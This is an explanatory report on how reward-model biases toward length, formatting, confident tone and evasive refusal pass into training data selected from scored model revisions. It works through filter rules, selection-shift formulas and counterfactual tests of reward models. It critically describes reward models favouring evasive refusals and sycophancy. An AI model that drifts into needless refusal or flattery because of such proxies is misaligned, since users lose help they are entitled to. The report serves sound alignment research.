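# How reward-model biases pass into training data built from filtered revisions

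## How scored revisions become training data

Developers first train a language model on very large amounts of text, then on examples of good responses. Models now write many of these examples themselves. In one arrangement, a model answers a prompt and then rewrites its answer. A second model, called a reward model (or a preference model in some papers), scores each rewritten version, or revision. The developers keep the revisions with high scores as training examples, and the rule for choosing them by score is called the filter.

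The score is a proxy for quality, and it can be wrong in a consistent direction. A reward model is biased when it rewards a feature of a response more than that feature improves the response. Length bias rewards words that add no useful content. A bias towards confident tone favours flat statements over answers that admit warranted doubt. Formatting bias rewards headings, bullet points or bold type whether or not they improve the response. A bias towards evasive refusal favours declining or deflecting a request over engaging with it safely.

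When a filter has one of these biases, the favoured feature is more common among the revisions it keeps than among all the revisions, and the next model learns from the ones it keeps. Few studies measure this effect on revisions directly. Most of the evidence comes from two related methods, best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-N sampling keeps the highest-scoring of N separate responses that a model writes to one prompt, while reinforcement learning adjusts the model step by step towards responses that score well.

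### From first answer to revision

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic illustrate the rewriting loop with a user who asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which recommended an app for doing this. They then instructed the model to identify what was harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. In its critique, the model wrote that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and is possibly illegal. Finally, the researchers instructed it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the revision advised against the hack, citing privacy and possible legal trouble.

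A revision has the same form as a first answer, so the model can critique and revise it again. Bai and colleagues ran this loop four times for each of 182,831 prompts, choosing one of 16 written principles at random each time. In the samples they read, the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and later ones helped less obviously. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the answers they replaced. Large models scored nearly as high on harmlessness when asked to revise without writing a critique first.

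Rewriting an answer takes more effort than drawing another one, but a revision can repair a particular fault and leave the rest alone. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), which builds fine-tuning data by alternating refinement and judgement, compared its refined answers with the best of ten fresh ones. GPT-4, as the judge, preferred the refined answer 98.4% of the time, after an average of 3.4 rounds. The margin is large, but it reflects another language model's preferences, and some of it could come from the same biases this report describes.

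The original Constitutional AI recipe did not filter revisions by score. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned on revisions from all four passes, together with ordinary answers to requests for help. At this stage they used preference models only to plot how scores changed from one revision to the next. A preference model first influenced the new assistant's training in a later stage, reinforcement learning. Other pipelines introduced the practice of scoring revisions to discard some of them.

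### How a reward model learns its scores

To filter revisions of the wifi answer, a developer needs a score for each one, which a reward model can provide. A reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers add a small output layer that turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and response into a single score. They then train the reward model on comparisons in which a person or another model has marked the better of two responses to the same prompt.

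Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out the standard way to turn such marks into scores. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired contests. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

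where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices on record become probable. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, it minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.82 and a loss of 0.20. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same figures, because only the gap enters the formula. Since every comparison pairs two responses to one prompt, the loss does not fix the overall level of scores for each prompt. Adding five points to the score of every answer to the wifi question would not change the loss. This causes problems later for filters that apply one cut-off to all prompts.

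A comparison records the prompt, the winning response and the losing one, but not why the winner was chosen. An annotator might pick one reply to the wifi question because it explains the legal risk, but that reply might also be three times as long as the other and use bullet points. A higher score for explaining the law would reduce the loss on this pair, but so would a higher score for length or for bullet points.

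A simplified reward model makes the mechanism visible. Let the score be a weighted sum of measurable features, $r = \sum_k w_k f_k$, and let $p$ be the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded choice. One step of training then changes each weight in proportion to

$$(1 - p)\,\big(f_k(y_c) - f_k(y_r)\big).$$

If a reward model is a weighted sum of features, training on a comparison raises the weight of every feature the winner has more of, whether or not the annotator cared about it. Other comparisons can lower that weight, as when a short, accurate reply beats a long, padded one. But if winners are usually longer and the model can measure accuracy only roughly, length keeps some of its weight. Real reward models are large neural networks, but they are trained with the same loss. Annotators may also like long answers, in which case the bias is in the labels and more labels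 of the same kind will not remove it.

The finished model gives a score with no more explanation than its training data contained. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) counts this single score among the design's main weaknesses because the score does not show which criteria produced it. A developer who sees 1.9 for one revision and 1.1 for another cannot tell from the numbers whether the first gives better advice or just more advice.

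### Three rules for keeping a revision

In this example with invented scores, a reward model with a length bias, a formatting bias and a bias towards confident tone scored five revisions of the wifi answer. The first answer, which recommended the app, scored −0.8.

| Revision | Score | Best of five | Threshold of 1.2 | Outscores the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: advises against it, says it may bring legal trouble | 1.1 | discard | discard | keep |
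| Same advice at three times the length | 1.9 | keep | keep | keep |
| Same advice under headings, with bullet points | 1.4 | discard | keep | keep |
| Same advice, with "will" in place of "may" | 1.3 | discard | keep | keep |
| "I can't help with that", and nothing more | 0.2 | discard | discard | keep |

The best-of-N rule keeps only the highest-scoring of N revisions, so it yields one training example per prompt, however good or bad the group is. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) applied it to revisions in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, keeping the best of five. Their scorer was a language model answering a yes-or-no question rather than a model trained on comparisons. The rule is better known from pipelines that sample new answers instead of revisions, where fine-tuning on the highest-scoring answers is called rejection sampling. Lambert reports that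 successful versions have sampled 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

One variant pools the answers to all prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones overall. Lambert's worked example has five prompts with four answers each. Keeping the top answer per prompt selects one answer for every prompt, while keeping the top five overall selects two for the third prompt and none for the fifth. This variant therefore changes which prompts the next model trains on, as well as which answers.

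A threshold rule keeps every revision that scores above a fixed value. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool for preparing training data that uses such a rule, with a threshold of 0.7 in the main examples. Its scorer is a language model that rates qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and depth, and averages the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. A Bradley-Terry reward model has no such fixed scale. Its training doesn't fix the overall level of scores for each prompt, so a single threshold may admit every revision of one answer and none of another for reasons unrelated to quality.

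Under the improvement rule, a revision must outscore the answer it replaces. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) made this comparison in its experiments to avoid forcing changes to answers that were already good, but did not use it to build training data. Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina (2025), in *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models*, use the rule to select training examples. They also test a looser version that accepts ties when the original was already good enough. Because the rule compares answers to the same prompt, the arbitrary baseline of the scores for that prompt cancels out.

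The scorer determines how strict the improvement rule is. Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave an answer 1 if it contained the reference answer and 0 if it did not, so a revision could pass only by turning a wrong answer into a right one. A reward model gives finely graded scores, which lets a revision pass with any gain, however small. A revision that repeats the original and adds a bulleted summary passes if the score rises from 1.10 to 1.12. The rule is even weaker when the original is poor. In the table, the evasive refusal passes because nearly any response would outscore the original, which recommends a hacking app.

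Dropping the filter would remove its biases, but it could also make training less effective. Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained two models, and for one of them, Phi3-Mini, the more corrections the filter let through, the less the model's corrections improved (a correlation of −0.51) when each round of training continued from the last. Their reward measured only correctness, so the result supports filtering for correctness but doesn't show whether a filter that also rewards style is worth using.

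### What fine-tuning learns from the kept set

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given responses. In the wifi case the training example consists of the user's question and a revision that passed the filter. The first answer, the critique and the score all drop out. For a response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

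where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token. As Lambert explains, this is the loss from the first round of training on general text, except that developers leave the tokens of the prompt out of the sum, so that the model learns to write responses and not questions.

The formula has no term for the reward score, so the 1.3 revision and the 1.9 revision count equally once both have passed the threshold. The formula also does not separate the useful part of a response from the part that merely raised its score. The fine-tuned model learns the headings and the certainty about prosecution along with the advice about privacy, from the same examples and in the same way.

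### The reviser and the filter

The reviser, the model that rewrites the answers, may add bullet points, and the filter may then favour the revisions that have them when selecting the kept set. A better reward model will not stop the reviser from adding them.

Rewriting and filtering can each change the average of a measurable feature, or trait, and the two changes add up. Suppose the first answers average 120 tokens, the full pool of revisions 180, and the kept set 210. Rewriting added 60 tokens and filtering added 30. The selection shift is the change from filtering, or the trait's average in the kept set minus its average in the pool. A filter can only choose among the revisions it receives, so it can't select an evasive refusal if the reviser never writes one. Likewise, if every revision has bullet points, the selection shift for bullet points is zero even though all the training data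 has them.

The Constitutional AI recipe revised responses but did not filter them by score, so its revision data contained no selection shift. Reward-model bias could still have entered through the reviser, which Bai and colleagues had already trained by reinforcement learning against a preference model. The reviser may have learned to write in whatever ways that preference model over-rewarded.

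A random control can separate the effect of the reward model's choices from that of the reviser's writing. The exercises in Lambert's book compare each model trained on reward-selected answers with one trained on randomly selected answers, to check whether the reward model helps. In the same comparison with revisions, both models learn from the reviser's writing but only one learns from the reward model's choices, so the difference between them shows the filter's effect.

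The scorer's effect on the data is harder to separate from the reviser's when the scorer also guides the rewriting. In the tool that Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe, a response that fails the threshold can be rewritten. The program prompts the generating model to improve the quality that the judge rated lowest, and includes the judge's note on the weakness. The same judge then scores the rewrite, which joins the kept set if it passes. If the low rating was for depth, the rewrite will probably be longer. In a comparison of the rewrites before and after the final filter, that extra length would appear to come from the reviser, although the judge's rating prompted it.

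## What a score-based filter selects: the mathematics

A filter changes how common a trait is only when revisions with the trait pass at a different rate from the rest. Suppose 20 of 100 revisions are evasive refusals. If half of the refusals and a quarter of the other revisions pass, the kept set has 10 refusals and 20 other revisions, so the share of refusals rises from 20% to 33%.

The same bookkeeping works for any trait and any filter. Let $g(y)$ be the amount of the trait in revision $y$: its token count, say, or 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. Let $k(y)$ be the chance that the filter keeps $y$, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for an average over the pool. Revisions enter the kept set in proportion to $k$, so the selection shift is

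$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[g\,k]}{\mathbb{E}[k]} - \mathbb{E}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g\,k] - \mathbb{E}[g]\,\mathbb{E}[k]}{\mathbb{E}[k]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g, k)}{\mathbb{E}[k]}.$$

The covariance is positive when revisions with more of the trait tend to be more likely to pass, and negative when they tend to be less likely. For the refusals, the covariance is 0.04 and the filter keeps 30% of the pool, which gives 0.04/0.30, or about 13 percentage points. The reward model enters the formula only through $k$, so we still need to find $k$ for each filtering rule.

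### Best-of-N

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the shift for best-of-N sampling. Its subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but its Theorem 3 holds for any trait with bounded values. The theorem covers answers that a model samples for one prompt. It also applies to revisions if each of the N revisions is an independent draw from everything the reviser might write for one first answer.

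The theorem uses the reward quantile $U(y)$, the share of the pool that scores no higher than $y$. A revision with the median score has $U = 0.5$, and the best possible revision has $U = 1$. If $\mathbb{E}_N$ is the average over revisions that best-of-N keeps, then

$$\mathbb{E}_N[g] - \mathbb{E}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big).$$

The proof takes four steps.

1. Pick one of the N draws and call it $y$. Each other draw scores lower with probability $U(y)$, so all $N-1$ of them do with probability $U(y)^{N-1}$.
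2. Any of the N draws could be the winner, and they are interchangeable. The average of the trait in the winner is therefore $N\,\mathbb{E}[g\,U^{N-1}]$.
3. Let $g$ equal 1 for every revision. The winner's average is then 1 as well, so $N\,\mathbb{E}[U^{N-1}] = 1$.
4. Step 3 makes it possible to write $\mathbb{E}[g]$ as $N\,\mathbb{E}[g]\,\mathbb{E}[U^{N-1}]$. Subtracting this from the result of step 2 leaves $N$ times the covariance.

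The quantity $N\,U^{N-1}$ is how many times more likely a revision is to be selected by best-of-N than by a single draw. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the same weight. At N = 4, it is 4 for the top of the pool and 0.5 for the median revision. At N = 16, it is 16 for the top and about 0.0005 for the median, so the traits of the selected revisions depend almost entirely on the highest scorers. Because the weight never exceeds N, best-of-4 cannot make a trait more than four times as common. Because $U$ depends only on rank, adding a constant to every score for a prompt, or doubling every score, does not change the weights.

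### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

A similar formula holds for reinforcement learning. The usual objective rewards a high average score and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation, the exact solution multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{\beta r(y)}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues follows by the same subtraction as before:

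$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[g] - \mathbb{E}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r}\big].$$

When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$ and the shift is close to $\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)$. Theorem 2 extends this to a set of prompts. If the covariance between the trait and the score is positive on average across the set, sufficiently light optimisation makes the trait more common.

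Heavier optimisation can reverse the direction of the change. In a counterexample from Shapira and colleagues, every response with the trait scores 1, while responses without it usually score 0 and occasionally score something high. If that high score is 5 and occurs one time in ten, responses without the trait average only 0.5, and light optimisation favours the trait. Once $\beta$ passes about 0.3, the rare 5s carry enough weight to make the trait less common than it was at the start. The average gap in scores is still a useful guide, because its sign predicted the direction of the change in the best-of-N experiments that accompany the theorems.

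Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them, so a single extremely high score affects reinforcement learning more. Since $U^{N-1} = e^{(N-1)\ln U}$, best-of-N gives exactly the same distribution as penalised training with $\ln U$ as the reward and $\beta = N-1$. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) connects the two methods differently, by picking one of the N draws at random, with higher probability for higher scores. The KL divergence between its output distribution and the penalised solution shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

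For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the formula simplifies. If a share $p$ of the pool has the trait, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ among responses with and without it, then

$$\text{shift} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

The formula for best-of-N has the same factor $p(1-p)$, but it uses averages of $U^{N-1}$ instead of $m_1$ and $m_0$ and multiplies by $N$ instead of $1/Z$. The factor is 0.25 when half the pool has the trait, about 0.01 when one response in a hundred has it, and zero when all or none do.

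### Worked example: evasive refusals

Let 20% of the pool refuse evasively, and let a refusal outscore an answer 70% of the time. Best-of-2 draws two refusals in 4% of cases and keeps one of them. In 32% of cases it draws one refusal and one answer, and keeps the refusal 70% of the time. In the remaining 64% there is no refusal to keep. The kept set therefore contains

$$0.04 + 0.32 \times 0.70 = 0.264,$$

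or 26.4% refusals, a shift of 6.4 points.

With a win rate of $q$, the general formula for the shift under best-of-2 reduces to $2p(1-p)(q - \tfrac{1}{2})$. At a 70% win rate, a pool with 50% refusals gives a kept set with 60%, and a pool with 1% gives one with 1.4%. The second shift is only 0.4 percentage points, but it makes refusals 40% more common, compared with 20% in the first pool, so a developer who watches only percentage points could overlook it.

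A win rate is enough to determine the outcome for two draws, but not for more. The table below shows the outcome for larger N under two invented patterns of scores, both with 20% refusals and a 70% win rate. In the first pattern, all refusals get about the same score, which is higher than 70% of the answers' scores. In the second, 70% of refusals outscore every answer and the other 30% score below every answer.

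| Revisions drawn | Refusals kept, all scoring alike | Refusals kept, most at the very top |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| 4 | 23.5% | 45.3% |
| 16 | 1.2% | 91.0% |

In the first pattern, a refusal is kept only if none of the 16 draws comes from the best 30% of answers, and at least one nearly always does. In the second pattern, one top-scoring refusal among the draws is enough for a refusal to be kept. A reward model that usually scores refusals above answers in pairwise tests could therefore nearly eliminate refusals from a best-of-16 kept set or fill the set with them, and predicting which will happen requires the full distribution of scores.

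### Worked example: length

Length varies by degree, and a normal approximation handles it well enough for rough planning. It assumes that the scores in the pool follow a bell curve and that average length rises in a straight line with score. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of length in the pool and $\rho$ the correlation between length and score. A revision that scores one standard deviation higher is then $\rho\sigma$ tokens longer on average. The winner of N draws scores, on average, as many standard deviations above the mean as the largest of N standard normal values, so

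$$\text{shift} = \rho\,\sigma\;\mathbb{E}[\text{max of } N].$$

Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an integral for values of this kind. For the largest it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{max of } N] = N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,\varphi(z)\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve and $\Phi(z)$ the share of it below $z$. This is Theorem 3 again, with the score itself as the trait and $\Phi(z)$ as its quantile.

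Let the pool average 200 tokens, with $\sigma = 60$ and $\rho = 0.4$. Each standard deviation of score is then worth 24 tokens.

| Rule | Average score of the kept set, in standard deviations above the pool | Shift in tokens | Average length kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 0.56 | +14 | 214 |
| Best of 4 | 1.03 | +25 | 225 |
| Best of 16 | 1.77 | +42 | 242 |
| Top quarter of the pool | 1.27 | +31 | 231 |

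Best-of-4 and the top-quarter rule both keep one revision in four, but best-of-4 takes the best revision from every group of four, even the weak groups. The top-quarter rule leaves out the weak groups' winners, so it selects harder on the score and on everything correlated with it. Under best-of-N, the shift grows slowly with N. Generating four times as many revisions, 16 instead of 4, raises the shift by about 70%.

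If length and score are jointly normal, penalised reinforcement learning increases the average length by $\rho\sigma$ times the rise in the average score, where $\rho$ is the correlation between length and score, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of length, and the rise is measured in standard deviations of the score. Training that raised the average score by 1.03 standard deviations would add 25 tokens, the same as best-of-4.

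A correlation of 0.4 is at the upper end of some recent measurements. *PIKA* (2025), which builds synthetic training data, scored five candidate responses to each of 5,000 prompts and found a correlation of 0.31 between length and reward. The chosen responses were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the longest candidate won for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.37 for two reward models, from Skywork and AllenAI. *PIKA* concludes that length is not the dominant factor in the scores, which seems right. Even so, with $\rho = 0.31$ and the same pool, selection would raise the average length by 19 tokens at N = 4 and 33 at N = 16.

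These figures may also mix correlations within prompts with correlations between prompts. Best-of-N compares revisions of one answer, so only the correlation within a prompt matters. Differences between prompts also affect what passes a fixed threshold or falls in a top quarter taken across many prompts. In a simple example, half the prompts get revisions that average 100 tokens and a score of 0, and the other half get revisions that average 300 tokens and a score of 2. Within each prompt, scores have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to length. Best-of-N leaves the average length at 200 tokens. A threshold of 1 keeps 16% of the short group and 84% of the long one, which raises the average to 268 tokens even though the scores don't favor longer revisions of the same answer.

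The two correlations can differ in practice. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) retested a published correction for length bias on five reward models. On one set of prompts, it reduced the average absolute correlation between length and score, computed across all prompts, from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the four strongest reward models ended with negative correlations. A best-of-N filter using their corrected scores would therefore favour shorter responses, even though the average correlation across all prompts was close to zero.

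The bell curve is an approximation. In *Sample, Don't Search* (2025), the scores of a model's responses to one prompt looked like a mixture of several bell curves. A pool with one cluster of refusals and another of answers could easily look like this, and the straight-line formula may then be quite inaccurate at large N. Developers who have a scored pool don't need the approximation, because they can rank the revisions of each answer by score, raise the quantiles to the power $N-1$ and compute the covariance of the results with any trait they can measure, before training anything.

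### Worked example: beating the original

Under the improvement rule, a reward model's bias can give the revision a head start over the original answer. Let the change in quality from one revision to the next vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, on the reward model's scale, so that revision helps as often as it hurts. Let each added token earn 0.01 points regardless of content. A revision that adds 60 tokens starts 0.6 points ahead and passes unless its quality falls by more than that:

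$$P(\text{pass}) = \Phi(0.6) \approx 0.73.$$

Without the length bonus it would pass 50% of the time. With 180 extra tokens it would pass 96% of the time.

The extra passes lower the quality of the kept set. When the filter scores only quality, the revisions that pass are better than their originals by 0.80 points on average. With the 60-token head start, the average gain falls to 0.46 points, and 31% of the revisions that pass are worse than their originals.

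This example has no selection shift in length, because every revision adds the same 60 tokens whether or not it is kept. The bias still lengthens the training data if the developers use the original answer whenever a revision fails. The data then grows by 0.73 × 60, or about 44 tokens per example, instead of the 30 it would grow without the bias. The shift appears only when some revisions add more tokens than others. If half of them add 60 tokens and pass 73% of the time, and the other half add none and pass 50% of the time, the average addition rises from 30 tokens in the pool to about 36 in the kept set.

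### A shift without a bias

None of these formulas refers to the reason for the correlation between a trait and the score. If better revisions also tend to be longer, a reward model that measured quality perfectly would still select longer revisions. Write the score as $r = q + w\,g$, where $q$ is the true quality of the revision, including whatever the trait contributes to it, and $w$ is the additional reward for the trait. Then

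$$\mathrm{Cov}(g, r) = \mathrm{Cov}(g, q) + w\,\sigma^2.$$

Only the second term is bias. The first is there because the trait accompanies quality.

Two invented reward models show how the same increase in length can have different causes. The first scores quality exactly, in a pool where length and quality have a correlation of 0.4. The second adds 0.0073 points per token to the quality score, in a pool where length and quality are unrelated. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and length has one of 60 tokens, both models have $\rho = 0.4$, and both lengthen a best-of-4 kept set by 25 tokens. But the quality of the kept set rises by 1.03 standard deviations with the first model and 0.94 with the second. Detecting that difference requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the reward model.

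Length often accompanies quality. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. The median answer from one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, grew from 505.5 to 1,904.5 characters, and both models' scores rose with length. The benchmark marks answers against lists of criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. The instruction to be detailed changed both content and length, so the rise in scores doesn't separate their effects.

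For comparison, *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model on open-ended prompts wrote longer answers on the benchmark Arena-Hard. A statistical adjustment for length and markdown formatting lowered their win rates by only 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points and left their ranking unchanged. This suggests that the training did more than make answers longer, though the adjustment doesn't show how much of the added length was useful.

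A trait can also shift because it is correlated with another trait that raises the score. Lamparth and colleagues show that when traits are normally distributed and the score is a weighted sum of them, a trait with zero weight still shifts if it is correlated with one that has a positive weight. Suppose the number of bullet points has zero weight in the score but a correlation of 0.5 with length, and no other connection with the score. With $\rho = 0.4$ for length, its correlation with the score is 0.2. If its standard deviation is 5, best-of-4 adds about one bullet point per response.

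The direction of such links can be unexpected. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts whose writers were at fault, according to other users. Responses that endorsed the writer were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A filter that favoured longer responses would therefore tend to remove endorsements, even if it did not score agreement. To find out which trait a reward model responds to, a tester has to change one trait and keep the rest of the response the same.

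### What the algebra assumes

Theorem 3 requires N independent draws, but the revisions in a chain are not independent. In Bai and colleagues' loop, each revision rewrote the one before it, so a heading added in the first pass could remain in all the later ones. The general formula $\mathrm{Cov}(g,k)/\mathbb{E}[k]$ still applies to a chain, but the developers would have to use the pipeline itself to estimate each revision's chance of being kept.

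The theorem also assumes that no two draws tie for the highest score. Long revisions rarely repeat word for word, but stock refusals do. If one refusal makes up 20% of the pool and outscores everything else, Theorem 3 gives a 40% chance that best-of-2 will keep it. The true chance is $1 - 0.8^2$, or 36%, because best-of-2 keeps the refusal whenever at least one of the two draws produces it. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* gives the exact formula when ties are possible. The chance of keeping a response is $F^N - (F^-)^N$, where $F$ is the share of the pool that scores no higher than that response and $F^-$ is the share that scores strictly lower. A judge that answers only yes or no produces ties constantly, so the rule for breaking them also affects which responses are kept.

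The results for reinforcement learning assume that training reaches the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues list this as a limitation, since real training has finite data and computing power, and the model cannot represent every distribution. All the formulas also cover only a single round, and a second round would start from a different pool.

The largest assumption is that the trained model reproduces the kept set, since the formulas describe the model only if it does. Supervised fine-tuning aims at this. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) writes the objective as minimising the KL divergence between the distribution of the examples and that of the model, which reaches zero only when the two are identical. In practice, developers stop training before that point, work from a limited number of examples and then use the model on prompts that were not among them. *Variational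 Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains a model to imitate best-of-N so that one draw can replace N, but claims this reduction only "to the extent this fine-tuning is successful".

When a model only partly imitates its training data, the choice of baseline also matters. Suppose a model's own answers average 140 tokens, and training on the best-of-4 kept set from the length example, which averages 225, moves it halfway to that average. Its answers will then average about 182 tokens, which is 42 more than before training but 18 fewer than the pool of revisions. Moving halfway towards the unfiltered pool would have brought the average to 170, so the filter accounts for about 12 of the 42 extra tokens and the reviser for the other 30.

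## Controlled tests of reward models: length and formatting

Testers use counterfactual pairs to separate bias from a preference for better content. Each pair consists of two versions of one response that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single trait. If the content is the same and the longer version scores higher, the difference in score is due to length.

The evidence on length and formatting comes from tests of scorers, not of models trained on filtered revisions. The test pairs resemble revisions in that a language model usually produces them by rewriting an answer.

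### Rewriting twice

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) give the example of testing whether a reward model favours positive sentiment. If the negative reviews in the test set also have more typos, the difference in average scores reflects both sentiment and typos. It can therefore suggest a large effect of sentiment even when the reward model ignores sentiment.

A language model that rewrites a response to change its sentiment rarely changes only the sentiment. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this problem using a trait that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite those reviews so that they no longer did. GPT-4o also corrected the typos without being asked. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which makes it look as if the reward model penalises opening vowels.

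The solution is to rewrite the first rewrite and compare the two. GPT-4o's second rewrite restored the opening vowel and kept the spelling correct, and the score stayed at −5.6. The estimated effect of the opening vowel is therefore zero, which is the right answer.

The same subtraction works for other traits. Let $t$ be the effect of the trait on the score, and $e$ the effect of everything else that a rewrite changes. If the original scores $r$, a rewrite that adds the trait scores $r + t + e$, and a second rewrite that takes the trait out again scores $r + e$. The two possible comparisons are

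$$\text{one rewrite: } (r + t + e) - r = t + e, \qquad \text{two rewrites: } (r + t + e) - (r + e) = t.$$

The method assumes that side effects are equally likely whether the rewrite adds or removes the trait, and that their effect on the score doesn't depend on the trait. In the vowel experiment, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the single-rewrite estimate drifted further from zero. The first assumption is harder to justify for length. A model may add an example when it lengthens a text and cut a caveat when it shortens one, and nothing guarantees that these side effects match.

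Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models of the time and found a much smaller effect of length than a comparison of averages suggested. They conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. That conclusion does not extend to every reward model, since later controlled tests have found large effects of length in both directions.

The error they identified also affects filters, because the improvement rule makes a single-rewrite comparison between a revision and the answer it replaces. A revision that corrects two typos and adds needless bullet points can pass because of the corrections, and the bullet points then enter the kept set even if the reward model gives them no credit.

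*DynaCF* (2026) avoids free rewriting by building its pairs with fixed rules for normal, maths and code examples. These rules change surface features while preserving the main content. They are predictable, but they work only for traits that a program can find. A program can delete the asterisks that mark bold type, for example, but it can't reliably remove padding. *RewardExplainer* (2026) still relies on rewriting, but tests each trait in both directions. It adds the trait to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, then looks for the expected change in score each time.

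### Reward models and human readers

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' choices with human readers'. They used double rewrites to make 100 pairs of responses for each of five traits: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. Four reward models scored both versions in each pair, and three people voted on which was better. Averaged over the traits, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases.

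The conflict was lowest for structure, at about 15%. Reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. Reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. Conflict was highest for jargon and vagueness, at above 50% for each. Three LLM judges (general-purpose language models prompted to compare answers) differed most from people on length and vagueness.

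These conflict rates should be compared with the rates expected by chance. Two raters who each chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, regardless of the pair, would disagree on only 19% of pairs. The low conflict on structure is therefore mostly because reward models and people both nearly always chose it. For jargon, reward models chose the technical version 47.5% of the time and people 20.9%. Independent choices at those rates would conflict on 48.5% of pairs, and the actual conflict rate was no lower. The reward models favoured jargon too often and also failed to pick out the answers where people found it useful.

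The human votes are a noisy standard, especially for length. Bharadwaj and colleagues report 71.9% agreement on the length pairs, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. This means the votes were unanimous on only about 16% of the length pairs that had a clear majority. The figure for vagueness is about 57%, but three of the paper's authors cast those votes because the questions needed expert knowledge.

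The answers in the vagueness pairs may also have differed in format. In the published example, people preferred an answer that discussed particular language models and training methods, while the reward model gave a higher score to a broad overview laid out as a series of labelled points. Because the reward models strongly favoured structured answers, that kind of layout could explain some of their apparent bias toward vagueness.

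### Padding a correct answer

Maths answers can be judged without relying on readers' tastes, because a padded solution is still correct. *One Bias After Another* used maths problems to test five reward models, and ran a separate test of hedged answers. For each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, a small Llama model wrote a correct answer, an incorrect answer and a more verbose version of the correct one. These averaged 171, 184 and 477 words, respectively.

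The test counts how often each correct version outscores the incorrect answer. If verbosity has no effect, the two percentages should be equal.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
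| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

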